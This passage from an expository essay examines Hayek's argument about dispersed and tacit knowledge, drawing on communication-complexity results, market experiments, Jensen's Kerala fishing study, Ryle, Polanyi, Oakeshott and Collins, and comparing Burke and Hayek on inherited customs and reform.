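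The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Goods must be divisible and people's preferences convex, which roughly means that they like a mixture of goods at least as well as an extreme. A small change in circumstances must not make the messages jump. Whether the market is the most efficient procedure also depends on how efficiency is defined. Mark Walker showed in *On the informational size of message spaces* that the Mount and Reiter result is true under some reasonable-looking definitions and false under others.

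Two limits matter more for Hayek's purposes. The theorems cover how many numbers are needed to check a proposed answer, but not how anyone came to propose it. In the apple example, the outsider already had the right price. The theorems also assume that people answer honestly. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, found that people generally have to communicate more when the procedure must also give them no reason to misreport.

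Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, dropped the assumption of divisible goods, and their result partly supports Hayek's case and partly weakens it. They measured efficiency by adding up how much money each person's allocation is worth to them, which makes sense if winners can compensate losers. They proved that any procedure that finds the best allocation must also reveal a set of prices that would support it, even if everyone is honest and nobody set out to use prices. For example, a planning office that found the best allocation by questionnaire would have collected enough information to work out those prices.

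The list of prices can be long. Suppose the government is selling two radio licences for neighbouring regions. One company would pay 30 for the pair and nothing for either licence alone. Another would pay 20 for either licence and nothing extra for the second. The pair is worth most to the first company. But each licence has to cost at least 20 to stop the second company from wanting one, so the pair costs at least 40, which is more than the first company will pay. Separate prices therefore can't get both licences to the first company. The seller needs a price for the pair as a package, and may need to quote different prices to different companies.

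With 30 licences there are more than a billion possible packages. Nisan and Segal proved that in the worst case an exactly efficient sale between two bidders takes at least as much communication as listing one bidder's value for every package. Even to guarantee anything better than selling all the licences to one bidder as a single lot, the bidders need communication that grows exponentially with the number of licences.

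Hayek's example of tin is a much easier case because every unit is alike and each further unit is worth less to its user, so a single price conveys nearly all the information needed. Nisan and Segal found that when goods are identical, people can get very close to the best allocation with very little communication. Hayek's example therefore favoured his argument. When the value of one thing depends heavily on who gets another, as it does with licences or landing slots, a short list of prices may leave out most of the relevant information. This doesn't support central planning either, because a planner would need just as much information.

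### Finding out what nobody knows yet

All these results assume that people already know what they want and what they can do. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek says that competition would be wasteful if that were so. Nobody would hold a race or an examination if they knew the result beforehand, and firms likewise compete because nobody knows in advance which product will sell or who can make it most cheaply. Through competition, people even find out which things are scarce.

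*Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, a post on economist Lynne Kiesling's blog *Knowledge Problem*, gives an example of knowledge that doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. Kiesling couldn't say in advance what a can of sparkling water is worth to her. She finds out at the airport, where the can costs $1.99 and the fountain is free, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. A planner who sent her a questionnaire beforehand would be asking for a fact that doesn't exist yet. This is a stronger point than the one about dispersed knowledge, because collecting information faster doesn't solve the problem. How much it matters depends on how well past choices predict future ones, and shops forecast sales of sparkling water quite well without knowing what any particular customer will do.

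Hayek assumed that competition would discover whatever is worth discovering. Michael Mandler (2017), in *Competitive information discovery*, shows that this can fail even in a market that meets the usual textbook conditions. If people expect a discovery to be worth little at future prices, they don't look for it, so they never learn that the expectation was wrong. For example, everyone might assume that a substitute for tin would fetch a poor price, and then nobody would do the research that could have proved otherwise. Mandler's result shows that the problem in Hayek's 1937 example of the brickmaker and the unknown clay can arise in competitive markets.

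Someone also has to pay to gather the information that prices convey. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz imagine traders who can buy a safe asset or a risky one. Traders can pay a fee to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance, and the rest is chance. Those who pay buy more when the news is good, which raises the price, so traders who haven't paid can learn something by watching it. Random changes in supply also move the price, so the traders who haven't paid can't be sure whether a rise reflects good news.

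If those random changes disappeared, the price would reveal everything that the informed traders knew. Nobody would then pay the fee, since anyone could read the news from the price for nothing. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no news, and it would be worth somebody's while to pay. The market can't settle in either state. Grossman and Stiglitz had no general proof of this, but they confirmed it in a worked example, which also shows how informative the price can be when some traders pay and others don't. The share of the discoverable news that the price fails to reveal is

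(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where *a* is how much traders dislike risk, *c* is the fee, and *n* is the variation in returns that research can uncover divided by the variation that it can't. If 2ac is about 0.18 and n is 1, the price misses a fifth of the news. If information is free, the price misses nothing. The amount of random noise isn't in the formula at all. More noise makes being informed more profitable, so more traders pay the fee, until the price is just as informative as it was before.

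This rules out the strong claim, sometimes attributed to Hayek, that market prices contain all the information anybody has. It is a weaker objection to what he wrote. His shippers and his arbitrageurs, who buy a good where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, earn their living from opportunities that prices don't yet fully reflect, and he said the adjustments were probably never perfect. Still, when information is expensive to gather and easy to copy, the people who gather it may capture too little of its value, and then prices will be poor guides even without a cartel or a price cap.

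### Can anyone test the theory?

In the 1968 lecture, Hayek argues that only someone who already knows the facts can measure how well competition uncovers them, and then the test isn't interesting. He says we can check only whether societies that rely on competition discover more than others do, and he thought history had shown that they do.

The Nobel lecture extends this doubt to economics in general. Prices and wages depend on particular facts that countless people know, and no observer can collect them all. Hayek compares the economist to a spectator at a ball game between well-matched players. The spectator can work out which game they are playing and what sorts of moves to expect, but he could predict the score only if he knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment. Hayek concludes that economists should settle for predicting patterns, and that governments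 should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen shaping an object.

Hayek's main example, unemployment, shows the difficulty of this position. He thought unemployment was mostly due to wages and prices that had drifted from the levels at which demand would match supply in each trade. He conceded that nobody could measure how far they had drifted, and used that to explain why his rivals' theory had better statistical support. But this leaves his own diagnosis with little support except its plausibility, because if officials can't know the right wage for a welder, he can't know that the present wage is wrong either.

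The narrower claim, that people with scattered information can find an efficient price, has proved quite easy to test. Vernon Smith (2010) called it the "Hayek hypothesis" in *Markets as Economizers of Information*, which first appeared in 1982. He had been running experimental markets with students since the 1950s. In the first session that he reported in 1962, eleven buyers each had a card with the most they could pay, from 75 cents to $3.25, and eleven sellers each had a card with the least they could accept, over the same range. Nobody saw anyone else's card. They called out bids and offers, and traded whenever someone accepted one. Supply and demand implied a price of $2.00, which only Smith knew. The average price was $1.80 in the first round of trading, $2.02 in the third and $2.03 in the fifth. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht (2022) report that Smith's later survey of laboratory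 markets found strong support for the hypothesis.

Hayek had called experiments like this uninteresting because the experimenter knows the answer. He dismissed them too quickly, since the participants don't know it, and it was far from obvious that they would reach it after a few rounds of shouting. But his point does limit what the sessions establish. Participants could read on their cards exactly what a unit was worth, so nobody had to discover a cost or a taste, and the sessions included no pollution or cartels.

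Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much a market's efficiency depends on the intelligence of its traders. They replaced the people with computer programs that made bids and offers at random. When the rules stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the programs captured between 97 and nearly 100 per cent of the possible gains in each of five markets, about as much as human traders did. Without that rule, they captured between 49 and 90 per cent. In a simple auction, then, most of the efficiency comes from the rules. This supports Hayek's view that participants needn't understand the process, but it also suggests that high efficiency in such a market is weak evidence that the traders have learned anything.

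The best-known field evidence comes from sardine fishing in the Indian state of Kerala. For *The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen surveyed 300 fishing boats every week across 15 beach markets while mobile phone service spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Before then, a captain at sea couldn't find out what other beaches were paying, and he usually landed at his own. One morning in January 1997, eleven boats at one beach found no buyers at any price, while 27 buyers on beaches within 15 kilometres had no fish to buy. Once captains could telephone ahead, prices at different beaches moved close together. Fishermen had been throwing away 5 to 8 per cent of the catch, but almost none afterwards. Their profits rose by about 8 per cent, and consumers paid about 4 per cent less. Service reached three stretches of coast at different times and the same change followed each time, so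 a good season or a change in tastes is unlikely to explain it.

Jensen's fishermen gained by acting on price differences, much as Hayek's arbitrageurs do. But every beach had a price before 1997, and those prices were of little use until phone masts went up. Jensen also compared markets with phones only to markets without them. He did not test a harbour office that used the same phones to tell each boat where to land, which might have done nearly as well for fifteen beaches and one kind of fish.

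## Knowledge that people use but cannot state

A fisherman in Kerala could find out the price of fish at another beach in a minute by telephone, but he couldn't have taught a beginner to land a boat in heavy surf that way. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, Gilbert Ryle, Michael Oakeshott, Hayek and Michael Polanyi each argued that skills depend on tacit knowledge of this kind. If they are right, a planner with perfect communications would still miss some of what people know. It doesn't follow that this knowledge is sound, or that a society's customs preserve it.

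### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means thinking of a suitable rule and then applying it. If playing chess well consisted of recalling maxims such as "castle early", a player would have to pick one that suits the position and work out how to apply it. He could do that cleverly or stupidly. If doing it cleverly meant consulting another maxim about how to choose maxims, he would have to choose and apply that one cleverly too, and so on without end, so he would never make a move. Since people do play chess well, they must do some things intelligently without consulting a rule first. Ryle compares this to borrowing, which is possible only if someone already has money.

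Ryle also imagines a strong player who tells a weak one every maxim he can think of. The weak player learns them all by heart and still plays badly, because he doesn't see when to use them. Written instructions have the same limit. Hertzberg (2023) notes in *Acting Automatically* that someone following a manual must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. A longer manual could explain screwdrivers, but the reader would still need some other ability that it didn't explain.

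Ryle's regress argument shows that a description of a skill can't by itself give anyone the skill, but it doesn't show that nobody could write the description. Ryle thinks it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," he writes, and cookery books exist because people have studied good cooks.

### Polanyi on faces and bicycles

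Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, uses attention to explain in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) why people so often fail to describe what they can do. Someone who recognises a friend attends to her face as a whole and is aware of her eyes and mouth only as parts of it. Polanyi calls his awareness of the face *focal* and his awareness of its parts *subsidiary*. To describe the features, he would have to attend to them one by one, and he would then lose sight of the whole face. Similarly, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play. People cannot observe some clues at all. For example, the eye muscles contract as a person follows a moving object, which helps him see it as one object of constant size, but nobody can observe this contraction in himself.

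Cycling works similarly. A rider who starts to topple has to steer into a curve toward the side the bicycle is leaning. The radius of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the angle of lean. At twice the speed, the rider needs a curve with four times the radius to correct the same lean. Most cyclists have never heard of this formula, and learning it wouldn't help them stay upright.

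Still, Polanyi has just stated the formula. He also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't say which syllables they were. The experimenters could have listed them, having chosen them. In both cases the knowledge is tacit for the person who has it, though somebody else can put it into words. Anyone who read the list could predict the shocks, whereas a beginner who read the formula would still fall off the bicycle.

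### Cookery, politics and grammar

Oakeshott, an English political philosopher, had already applied the idea to government. *Rationalism in Politics* (Oakeshott, 1947) divides the knowledge involved in any activity into two parts. *Technical* knowledge is whatever a person could put into precise rules, such as a recipe or the Highway Code. *Practical* knowledge exists only in use, and a learner acquires it by working beside someone who has it. A cook needs both, and so does a scientist, who must sense when a method is leading her astray. Rationalism is Oakeshott's term for the belief that only technical knowledge is really knowledge. A Rationalist politician thinks he can judge an institution with general principles and a clear head, and sees no loss in discarding what the people who run it know from practice.

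Oakeshott's own list of Rationalist projects suggests that this distinction settles little. It includes votes for women, the destruction of the Austro-Hungarian Empire and the Beveridge Report, which proposed Britain's post-war system of social insurance. These may all have started from a principle, but that doesn't show which of them did good. Votes for women is also an awkward example for him. If people acquire political judgement only by practising politics, women could not have acquired it fully while the law excluded them, so their inexperience was a poor reason to exclude them.

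*Rules, Perception and Intelligibility* (Hayek, 1962) begins with the example that Sowell later used, small children's command of grammar. Hayek focuses on what each speaker can do without knowing the rules, not on how a language develops, and he says the same is true of all skills. He also suggests that a sense of justice may resemble a feeling for grammar, so that people can recognise an unfair act without being able to state the rule it breaks.

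Ryle had dismissed talk of "implicit" knowledge of rules as a "shuffle". His view is compatible with Hayek's if Hayek's rules are regularities in what people do, which an observer might describe, and not sentences that people consult. But these regularities aren't necessarily good. A child can pick up a parent's fear of dogs as easily as the parent's grammar, whether or not the fear is justified.

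### Seven laboratories and a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who had to learn how to copy a new gas laser and could easily tell whether they had succeeded. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, and in the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment was fairly modest, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

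Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one working. Even then their first attempts often failed, and they had to go back with more questions. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed.

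Some gaps in the published articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove their success but hold back what a rival would need to repeat it. Other gaps were unintentional. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and gave it too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current) for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and could have copied it.

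Visitors could also pick up mistakes. For a later version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. But another British laboratory made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape with templates, and an American one successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

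Collins later decided that he had been mixing up different kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that someone else needs it.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body, as cycling does. Collins thinks that scientists could describe it in principle, even if riders couldn't use the description. If bicycles toppled slowly enough, a rider might have time to apply Polanyi's formula.
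- *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and Collins sees no way at present to make it explicit. He says that a machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

He later classed much of what the laser builders knew as relational. One sentence in an article could have stated the length of the wire, for example. The study is therefore weak evidence that some knowledge is impossible to write down.

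The laser case is much better evidence for the practical difficulty a planner would face. Asking the experts for everything relevant would not have been enough, because they didn't understand which details mattered. One of the laser's developers had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Better written instructions helped but were not enough. When a later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, an American laboratory decided to follow it, but began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

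Physicists could also benefit from the builders' skill without learning it. Two Canadian firms had started to manufacture the laser, and a British laboratory bought one after an attempt to build one failed. Its physicists could then use the beam without knowing how to build the device, much as the tin users in Hayek's example can respond to the closure of a mine they have never heard of.

### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

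Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that until Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) challenged it. On their view, a person who knows how to swim knows an ordinary fact about some way of swimming, namely that she could swim that way. They answer Ryle's regress argument by denying that people have to think about a fact before they can act on it. For example, someone who knows that a door opens inwards usually just pushes it.

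The difficulty is that a pupil may believe a swimming instructor who points to a swimmer and truthfully says, "That is a way you could swim", and still sink. Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil must grasp the fact in a practical way. Their critics wonder whether grasping it that way is just being able to swim. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, argues that they give no reason to take their proposal seriously.

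The argument about society doesn't depend on whether Ryle or Stanley and Williamson are right. A planner needs the swimmer to be able to pass on her knowledge in a report, and a fact that readers must grasp in a practical way is no easier to pass on than a skill. Stanley and Williamson's view would undermine a more ambitious argument, that know-how can't be criticized because it isn't a matter of truth. But Ryle doesn't support that argument either, since he thinks people can perform well or badly and critics can help them improve.

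### From a tacit skill to a wise custom

Whether a judgement is right is a separate question from whether the person making it can explain it. Polanyi describes scientific intuition as a skill for guessing, with only "a chance of guessing right". Collins encountered this problem when he extended his research from lasers to detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that physicists were trying to observe. Physicists could tell that a laser worked because it could make the laboratory wall smoke, but they couldn't agree on whether a detector worked because they didn't yet know whether it should detect anything. Building a detector presumably took as much unspoken skill as building a laser, but nobody ever confirmed the detection announced by Joseph Weber, who built the first one.

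A cyclist's skill deserves trust because mistakes quickly cause falls. Politics often lacks such a quick check, which is a weakness in Oakeshott's comparison of politics with cookery. A minister may have left office before anyone knows what a new law has done, whereas a cook can taste the soup while making it. Where outcomes are measurable, researchers can compare unexplained expert judgement with written rules, and they find that how well the experts do varies by field.

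Ryle's account of skill also excludes much customary behaviour, because he distinguishes skill from blind habit. A soldier who has learned to shoot notices his misses and corrects them, while a circus seal only repeats the trick it was drilled to perform. When villagers keep their cattle off the common until the usual date without ever looking at the grass, their behaviour is closer to blind habit than to skill.

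A skill that works may include steps that contribute nothing. An apprentice at the laboratory that supplied the electrode equations would probably have learned to machine the metal with great care. His lasers would have worked, so he would have had no reason to suspect that the care was unnecessary. Others found that out by taking a short cut. A custom with good results could also contain useless steps, and the people who follow it most faithfully would be the least likely to notice them.

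Some people in a society may also have a skill that its customs do nothing to spread. Among British laboratories building the same laser, one had filed its electrodes to shape while another lost perhaps six months and £2,000 struggling to machine them. The universities saw one another as competitors, and some didn't know that others were working on the laser. The knowledge belonged to particular people, who could share it, keep quiet about it or take it to another job.

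Collective tacit knowledge looks like a more promising case, because Collins locates it in society. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) reports that he compares the connections between people's brains to those between the neurons in a single brain. But much of this knowledge concerns what the group accepts. Collins gives the example of a martial artist who could win by hitting his opponent with a baseball bat, which would not be a proper move. A nineteenth-century army officer who sensed which insults called for a duel had the same sort of knowledge. He might have been unable to state the rule and still been right every time about what his fellow officers expected, but that did not justify shooting anyone.

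## Burke and Hayek on inherited practice

Inherited practices can be bad, as duelling was, and Burke and Hayek both accepted this. They still argued that people should favour such practices by default, and that anyone who wants to abolish one should have to show that the replacement will do better. Burke made this case against the French Revolution, and Hayek developed it into a theory of how customs evolve.

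### Burke's reasons for caution

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), now in *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*, is written as a letter to a young Frenchman. France's new National Assembly had confiscated the Church's lands and was replacing the old provinces with 83 departments. In London, the minister Richard Price had preached that the English had a right to dismiss their kings for misconduct and to frame a government for themselves. Burke thought the Assembly and Price were both throwing away things they didn't understand. He mixes together at least five reasons, none of which depends on the others.

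Burke defended inherited practice partly because he thought nobody knows enough to start afresh. He was afraid to let people live "each on his own private stock of reason", because he suspected that the stock was small, and thought they would do better to use "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". He argued that governing takes more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime, partly because a measure that does harm at first may turn out well much later, and an attractive one may end badly. He also said he had never seen a plan that wasn't improved by the remarks of people much less intelligent than its author. This is close to Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge, and it supports consulting other people now as much as it supports following inherited practice.

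Burke also defends *prejudice*, by which he means a settled judgement or feeling that a person holds before reasoning about a case. A cashier with a prejudice against stealing doesn't calculate the risk of being caught when a customer leaves a purse on the counter. Burke thought such a judgement is ready in an emergency, supplies a motive as well as a reason, and turns good conduct into a habit. But he praises only "just prejudice", so he needs a way to recognise the unjust kind. He recommends that thinkers look for the hidden wisdom in a prejudice, and adds that they seldom fail to find it. This ought to have worried him, because clever people can find a reason for almost anything, and a search that nearly always succeeds can't separate sound prejudices from unsound ones.

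His third reason is that institutions come to serve purposes that their critics overlook. Burke admitted that France's monasteries encouraged superstition and granted, for the sake of argument, that the monks were lazy. But the monasteries had a steady income, members who couldn't enrich themselves, and plans that outlasted any one life. Their rents had paid for libraries, archives and great buildings. Burke thought a capable statesman would have found new public uses for these resources, and he compared abolishing the monasteries to destroying the power of steam because nobody had yet put it to work. His argument allows for reform, since his ideal statesman has "a disposition to preserve, and an ability to improve" and reasons deliberately about what to do with the materials he has inherited.

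Burke also says that rage can pull down more in half an hour than foresight can build in a hundred years. He argues that comparisons between old institutions and new plans favor the plans, because everyone can see the faults of an institution they live under, while an untried plan has had no chance to show any.

Finally, gradual change spares people the misery of having their lives suddenly overturned, and it lets reformers see the result of each step before they take the next. The second benefit is in tension with Burke's own warning about delayed effects, because watching each step helps only if its effects show up before the next one.

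Critics usually attack the claim about accumulated wisdom. But even if earlier generations learned nothing, inherited practices are hard to rebuild once destroyed, which is a reason to change them carefully. This is a weak reason to keep a rule that could be suspended for a year and then restored, such as the villagers' date for letting cattle onto the common.

### Prescription

Burke's other key term, *prescription*, comes from property law, where someone who has held land long enough acquires a good title to it, even if a distant ancestor took it by force. Burke applied this to governments, saying that long usage "mellows into legality" those that began in violence. He noted that the National Assembly had hardly a year of such usage.

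Unlike prejudice, which concerns what people should believe, prescription concerns what they are entitled to keep. The argument for it is security, since nobody can plan with confidence if a legislature may demand the original justification for every holding. Burke thought this argument covered the monks as well, because the law had encouraged them to enter a way of life and then took away their homes and income for having done so. Prescription can therefore protect an institution that has no hidden wisdom. In a speech of 1782 against changing how the House of Commons was elected, Burke added that people should presume in favour of a government under which their nation has long flourished over any untried one. A government's age alone wouldn't support this presumption, because it depends on the nation having flourished.

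Burke wanted the English to treat their liberties as an entailed estate, which each holder may enjoy and improve but not squander. English lawyers had traced these liberties back to Magna Carta and earlier. Burke conceded that the lawyers might have got some of the history wrong, but said this strengthened his case, because it showed how devoted they were to precedent. He valued the habit of justifying reforms as restorations, even when the history behind them was doubtful.

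### Burke as a reformer

The *Reflections* appalled many of Burke's political friends, who were surprised because he had spent much of his career attacking the government and powerful interests. According to the Online Library of Liberty's *Burke and the French Revolution II*, associates of 25 years turned on him, and he denounced them as "New Whigs" who had abandoned the principles of the English Revolution of 1688.

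Burke supported the repeal of the Stamp Act in 1766, and in 1774 and 1775 he urged Parliament to stop taxing the American colonies. He argued that the taxes broke with Parliament's tradition of regulating the colonies' trade without taxing them for revenue. His position was brave, but it doesn't show that he would attack an old practice.

India is a better test, because there Burke attacked one long-established institution partly to defend others. The East India Company traced its charter back to 1600, and its defenders said that Parliament should not interfere with chartered rights. Burke replied in 1783 that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power, whereas the Company's charter created power and a monopoly. He argued that those who hold power over others hold it in trust and can lose it if they abuse it. He then spent years prosecuting Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general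 in Bengal, whom the House of Lords acquitted in 1795. Burke complained, among other things, that the Company had trampled on India's own ancient laws and families.

Burke was willing to attack slavery, though it was an old practice, but he did not want to end it quickly. Around 1780 he drafted a code for the slave trade and the West Indian plantations, which he sent to the minister Henry Dundas in 1792. It would have regulated the ships, protected enslaved people's marriages, provided schooling and let some of them buy their freedom. He intended it to end both the trade and slavery gradually. Burke wrote that the trade, considered by itself, deserved outright abolition, but he feared that a ban would only drive it out of the law's reach. Gradual reform usually protects people who have built their lives around the existing rules. In this case those people were the planters and traders, and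 the delay harmed the enslaved. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and slavery remained legal in the West Indian colonies until 1834.

### Hayek's theory of cultural evolution

Burke explains where experience might be stored, but not why good customs should outlast bad ones. In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek called Burke a "great seer" but said his work contained no systematic theory, which Hayek himself tried to supply. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he had already placed Burke in a British tradition with David Hume, Adam Smith and Adam Ferguson, who attributed institutions to the survival of what succeeded rather than to anyone's design. He placed Price and Godwin, though they were also British, in a rival French tradition.

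In Hayek's theory, a new practice begins when somebody departs from a custom, perhaps by accident. Suppose that most ports on a coast seize the goods of foreign merchants, but one doesn't because its people have a religious scruple about robbing guests. Merchants prefer to call there, so the port grows richer. It can feed more children, outsiders move in, and some neighbouring ports copy it. After a few centuries most of the coast respects foreigners' property, though the original scruple had nothing to do with trade. Hayek described this in 1979 as "a process of winnowing and sifting", a phrase Caldwell quotes.

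The advantage can be too small for anyone to notice. If two communities start at the same size and one grows half a per cent a year faster, it will be about four and a half times as large as the other after 300 years.

In 1960 Hayek stressed that people imitate successful institutions and habits, but in his later books he gave more weight to groups that outgrow and displace others. *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), which the philosopher W. W. Bartley prepared for the publisher after Hayek fell ill, applies the theory to rules about property, honesty, contract, trade and privacy. Hayek argues there that human instincts suit small bands whose members share food and aims. The rules that support a large trading society restrain those instincts, so people tend to resent rules they depend on for food. He doesn't claim that the process is Darwinian, since people pass on habits they have learned and learn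 from many others besides their parents. Cultures therefore change much faster than bodies do.

The theory also requires some people to ignore tradition while others keep it, because a society that punished every departure would have no new practices for evolution to select from. Hayek pointed out in 1960 that when only disapproval enforces a custom, a person with strong enough reasons can break it and others can see what happens, whereas a law usually changes for everybody at once.

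### The attack on constructivism

Hayek had two main objections to constructivism, the belief that institutions are sound only if people used reason to design them or can use it to justify them. He traced this belief to Descartes, who admired Sparta because one man had devised all its laws for a single end.

Hayek's first point is that designers suffer from what he called the "synoptic delusion", the fiction that one mind can know all the relevant facts. If a plan for a whole society looks clear and orderly, Hayek thinks that is because the planner has left out everything he doesn't know. Burke had said something similar about the plan to divide France into square departments, eighteen leagues by eighteen. The old boundaries were irregular, but people had found ways to live with their inconveniences. Burke was sure the new squares would create many local problems, though he admitted he didn't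 know France well enough to name them.

The second objection is that reason isn't older than custom. Hayek argued that human minds developed together with the practices of their groups, so no fully formed intellect ever stood outside society and designed it. He found it comical that books on evolution so often end by calling on reason to take control.

Even if this history is right, people may still be able to use reason to judge customs. A pupil who learned arithmetic from a teacher can still catch the teacher's mistakes. Hayek accepted this, provided that critics work piece by piece. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* (Gray, 1982) traces Hayek's position to Kant's view that nobody can step outside the human point of view. On that view, all criticism is *immanent*, meaning that people test one rule against others they still accept. In nineteenth-century England, for example,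 adults in general could own property and make contracts, but a wife's money and goods normally passed to her husband. A critic could attack the second rule by appealing to the first, without inventing a new morality.

This leaves open how much evidence a critic needs. Hayek says in *The Fatal Conceit* that an understanding of cultural evolution shifts the burden of proof onto reformers, but he doesn't say how heavy that burden is. Even an admirer, writing in *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, finds *The Fatal Conceit* not much help to anyone who wants clear advice.

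### Where Burke and Hayek differ

For Burke, inherited institutions improve because people notice faults and repair them. He compares the British constitution to a ship whose crew find their errors in reckoning, correct for them and sail on. Such repairs take good judgement, but they can happen within a single country. Hayek's process can work without anyone's judgement, but only if there are many groups with different rules and some of those groups lose. It therefore has few alternatives to select from when a whole country has one constitution and few comparable rivals.

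Burke also believed that God had willed the state as a means of perfecting human nature, and he described each society's contract as a clause in an eternal one. Hayek didn't assume this, and he said that surviving traditions aren't necessarily good, any more than cockroaches are. He claimed only that modern societies couldn't feed their present populations without certain rules. Burke's religion made him more reverent towards old institutions, but it also gave him a standard for condemning them, since he held that rulers answer to a law no human made.

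Burke and Hayek also valued commerce differently. Burke favoured free trade in grain, but he wrote that the state was more than a partnership in pepper and coffee, and he distrusted financiers who speculated in government debt. Hayek considered the growth of trade among strangers the great achievement of the inherited rules. He saw that it destroyed older ways of life, and he accepted this. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he discusses peasants in remote mountain valleys whose way of life is threatened by industry. He argues that they owe that way of life to earlier innovators, and that nomads probably complained just as much when farmers first fenced the pastures.

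Only Burke consistently wanted change to be slow. Hayek wanted deliberate changes to the rules to be piecemeal, but he welcomed rapid change that nobody had planned, and in 1960 he thought world peace depended on it. Burke might have liked a law that protected a village from a new railway, whereas Hayek would probably have seen it as an obstacle to evolution.

### An old rule of inheritance

Suppose the law in a farming valley has always passed each farm whole to the eldest son, and reformers want to divide farms equally among all the children. Each farm has 40 acres, a household needs 15, and families raise four children. After the reform, each child would inherit 10 acres, and a married couple who pooled their shares would have 20, which is enough. But if they also had four children, each couple in the next generation would have only 10. A government that watched the reform for 25 years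 might declare it a success just before farms became too small to support a household. The reform could still work if some heirs sold or rented their land to others and went into a trade.

A reformer following Burke would first find out what else depends on the old rule. The eldest son may be expected to support his parents in old age and pay for his brothers' apprenticeships, for example, and he may have worked for years without wages because he counted on getting the farm. A reform in Burke's spirit might keep the farms whole, require the heir to pay the other children something, and exempt families in which the heir had already earned the farm through unpaid work. If that worked, the payments could rise.

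Hayek's argument depends on whether families have had any choice. If the law has always compelled them to favour the eldest son, nobody has been able to try anything else, and the rule's long survival is poor evidence that it works. His theory supports letting owners leave their land as they like and seeing which arrangements other families copy. It gives little support to laws that compel owners either to favour the eldest son or to divide their land.

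Both presumptions could be overturned if a neighbouring valley with similar soil turned out to have divided its farms for a century and to be just as prosperous. There would then be much less reason to think the old rule held hidden wisdom. Burke's case would also weaken if the rule's other functions had disappeared, perhaps because the old now had pensions and there were jobs in a nearby town. For Hayek, it would matter whether families who were free to choose had stopped following the rule.

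Any such test has to include the children who inherited nothing. A survey of the valley would find large, well-kept farms but might miss the younger brothers and sisters who had left to look for work. Caution can also support either side. Divided farms are hard to put back together, but a daughter who spends her life in poverty because the government wanted more evidence can't get those years back.

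### Does the argument protect injustice?

Critics from Mary Wollstonecraft onwards have objected that the presumption in favor of inherited practice protects whoever benefits from an old injustice. Burke could reply that he never made it absolute. He held that people have a right to justice and to the fruits of their work, that power loses its protection when it is abused, and that even revolution may be justified as a last resort. He could add that sudden reform also creates victims, as the expulsion of the monks did.

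Burke's weak point is the evidence he used to judge whether an institution was working. "If the people are happy, united, wealthy, and powerful, we presume the rest," he wrote, but he was poorly placed to know whether they were happy. He reported finding little discontent with the clergy on a visit to France. In one provincial town he had spent his evenings with three senior churchmen, and he presumed that the clergy he met there by chance were a fair sample. Tenants on Church land might have told him something different. He also compared English radicals to a few noisy grasshoppers in a field of silent cattle, and took the silence for contentment, although most English adults had no vote and few other ways to express discontent.

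Hayek faces a similar charge. *Hayek and the Forces of History* describes a common criticism of him, that people must apparently accept whatever evolution produces. Gray replies that spontaneous order is a value-free idea, which explains how a pattern arose without endorsing it. That answers the charge, but a value-free idea can't by itself give anyone a reason to keep a custom, so Hayek needs separate evidence that the custom does some good. He partly accepts this in *The Fatal Conceit*, where he says that established rules need critical scrutiny because rulers have so often used force to interfere with their evolution.

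He also allows for correction by legislation. Judge-made law may come to favour a ruling elite, according to Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, and a new statute may then be the only practical remedy. In *Principles or Expediency?* (1971), Hayek says that people should be restrained only by universal rules of just conduct. Laws that give one race fewer rights than another fail that test. The valley's inheritance law is harder to classify because it applies to every family but always disadvantages the same children.

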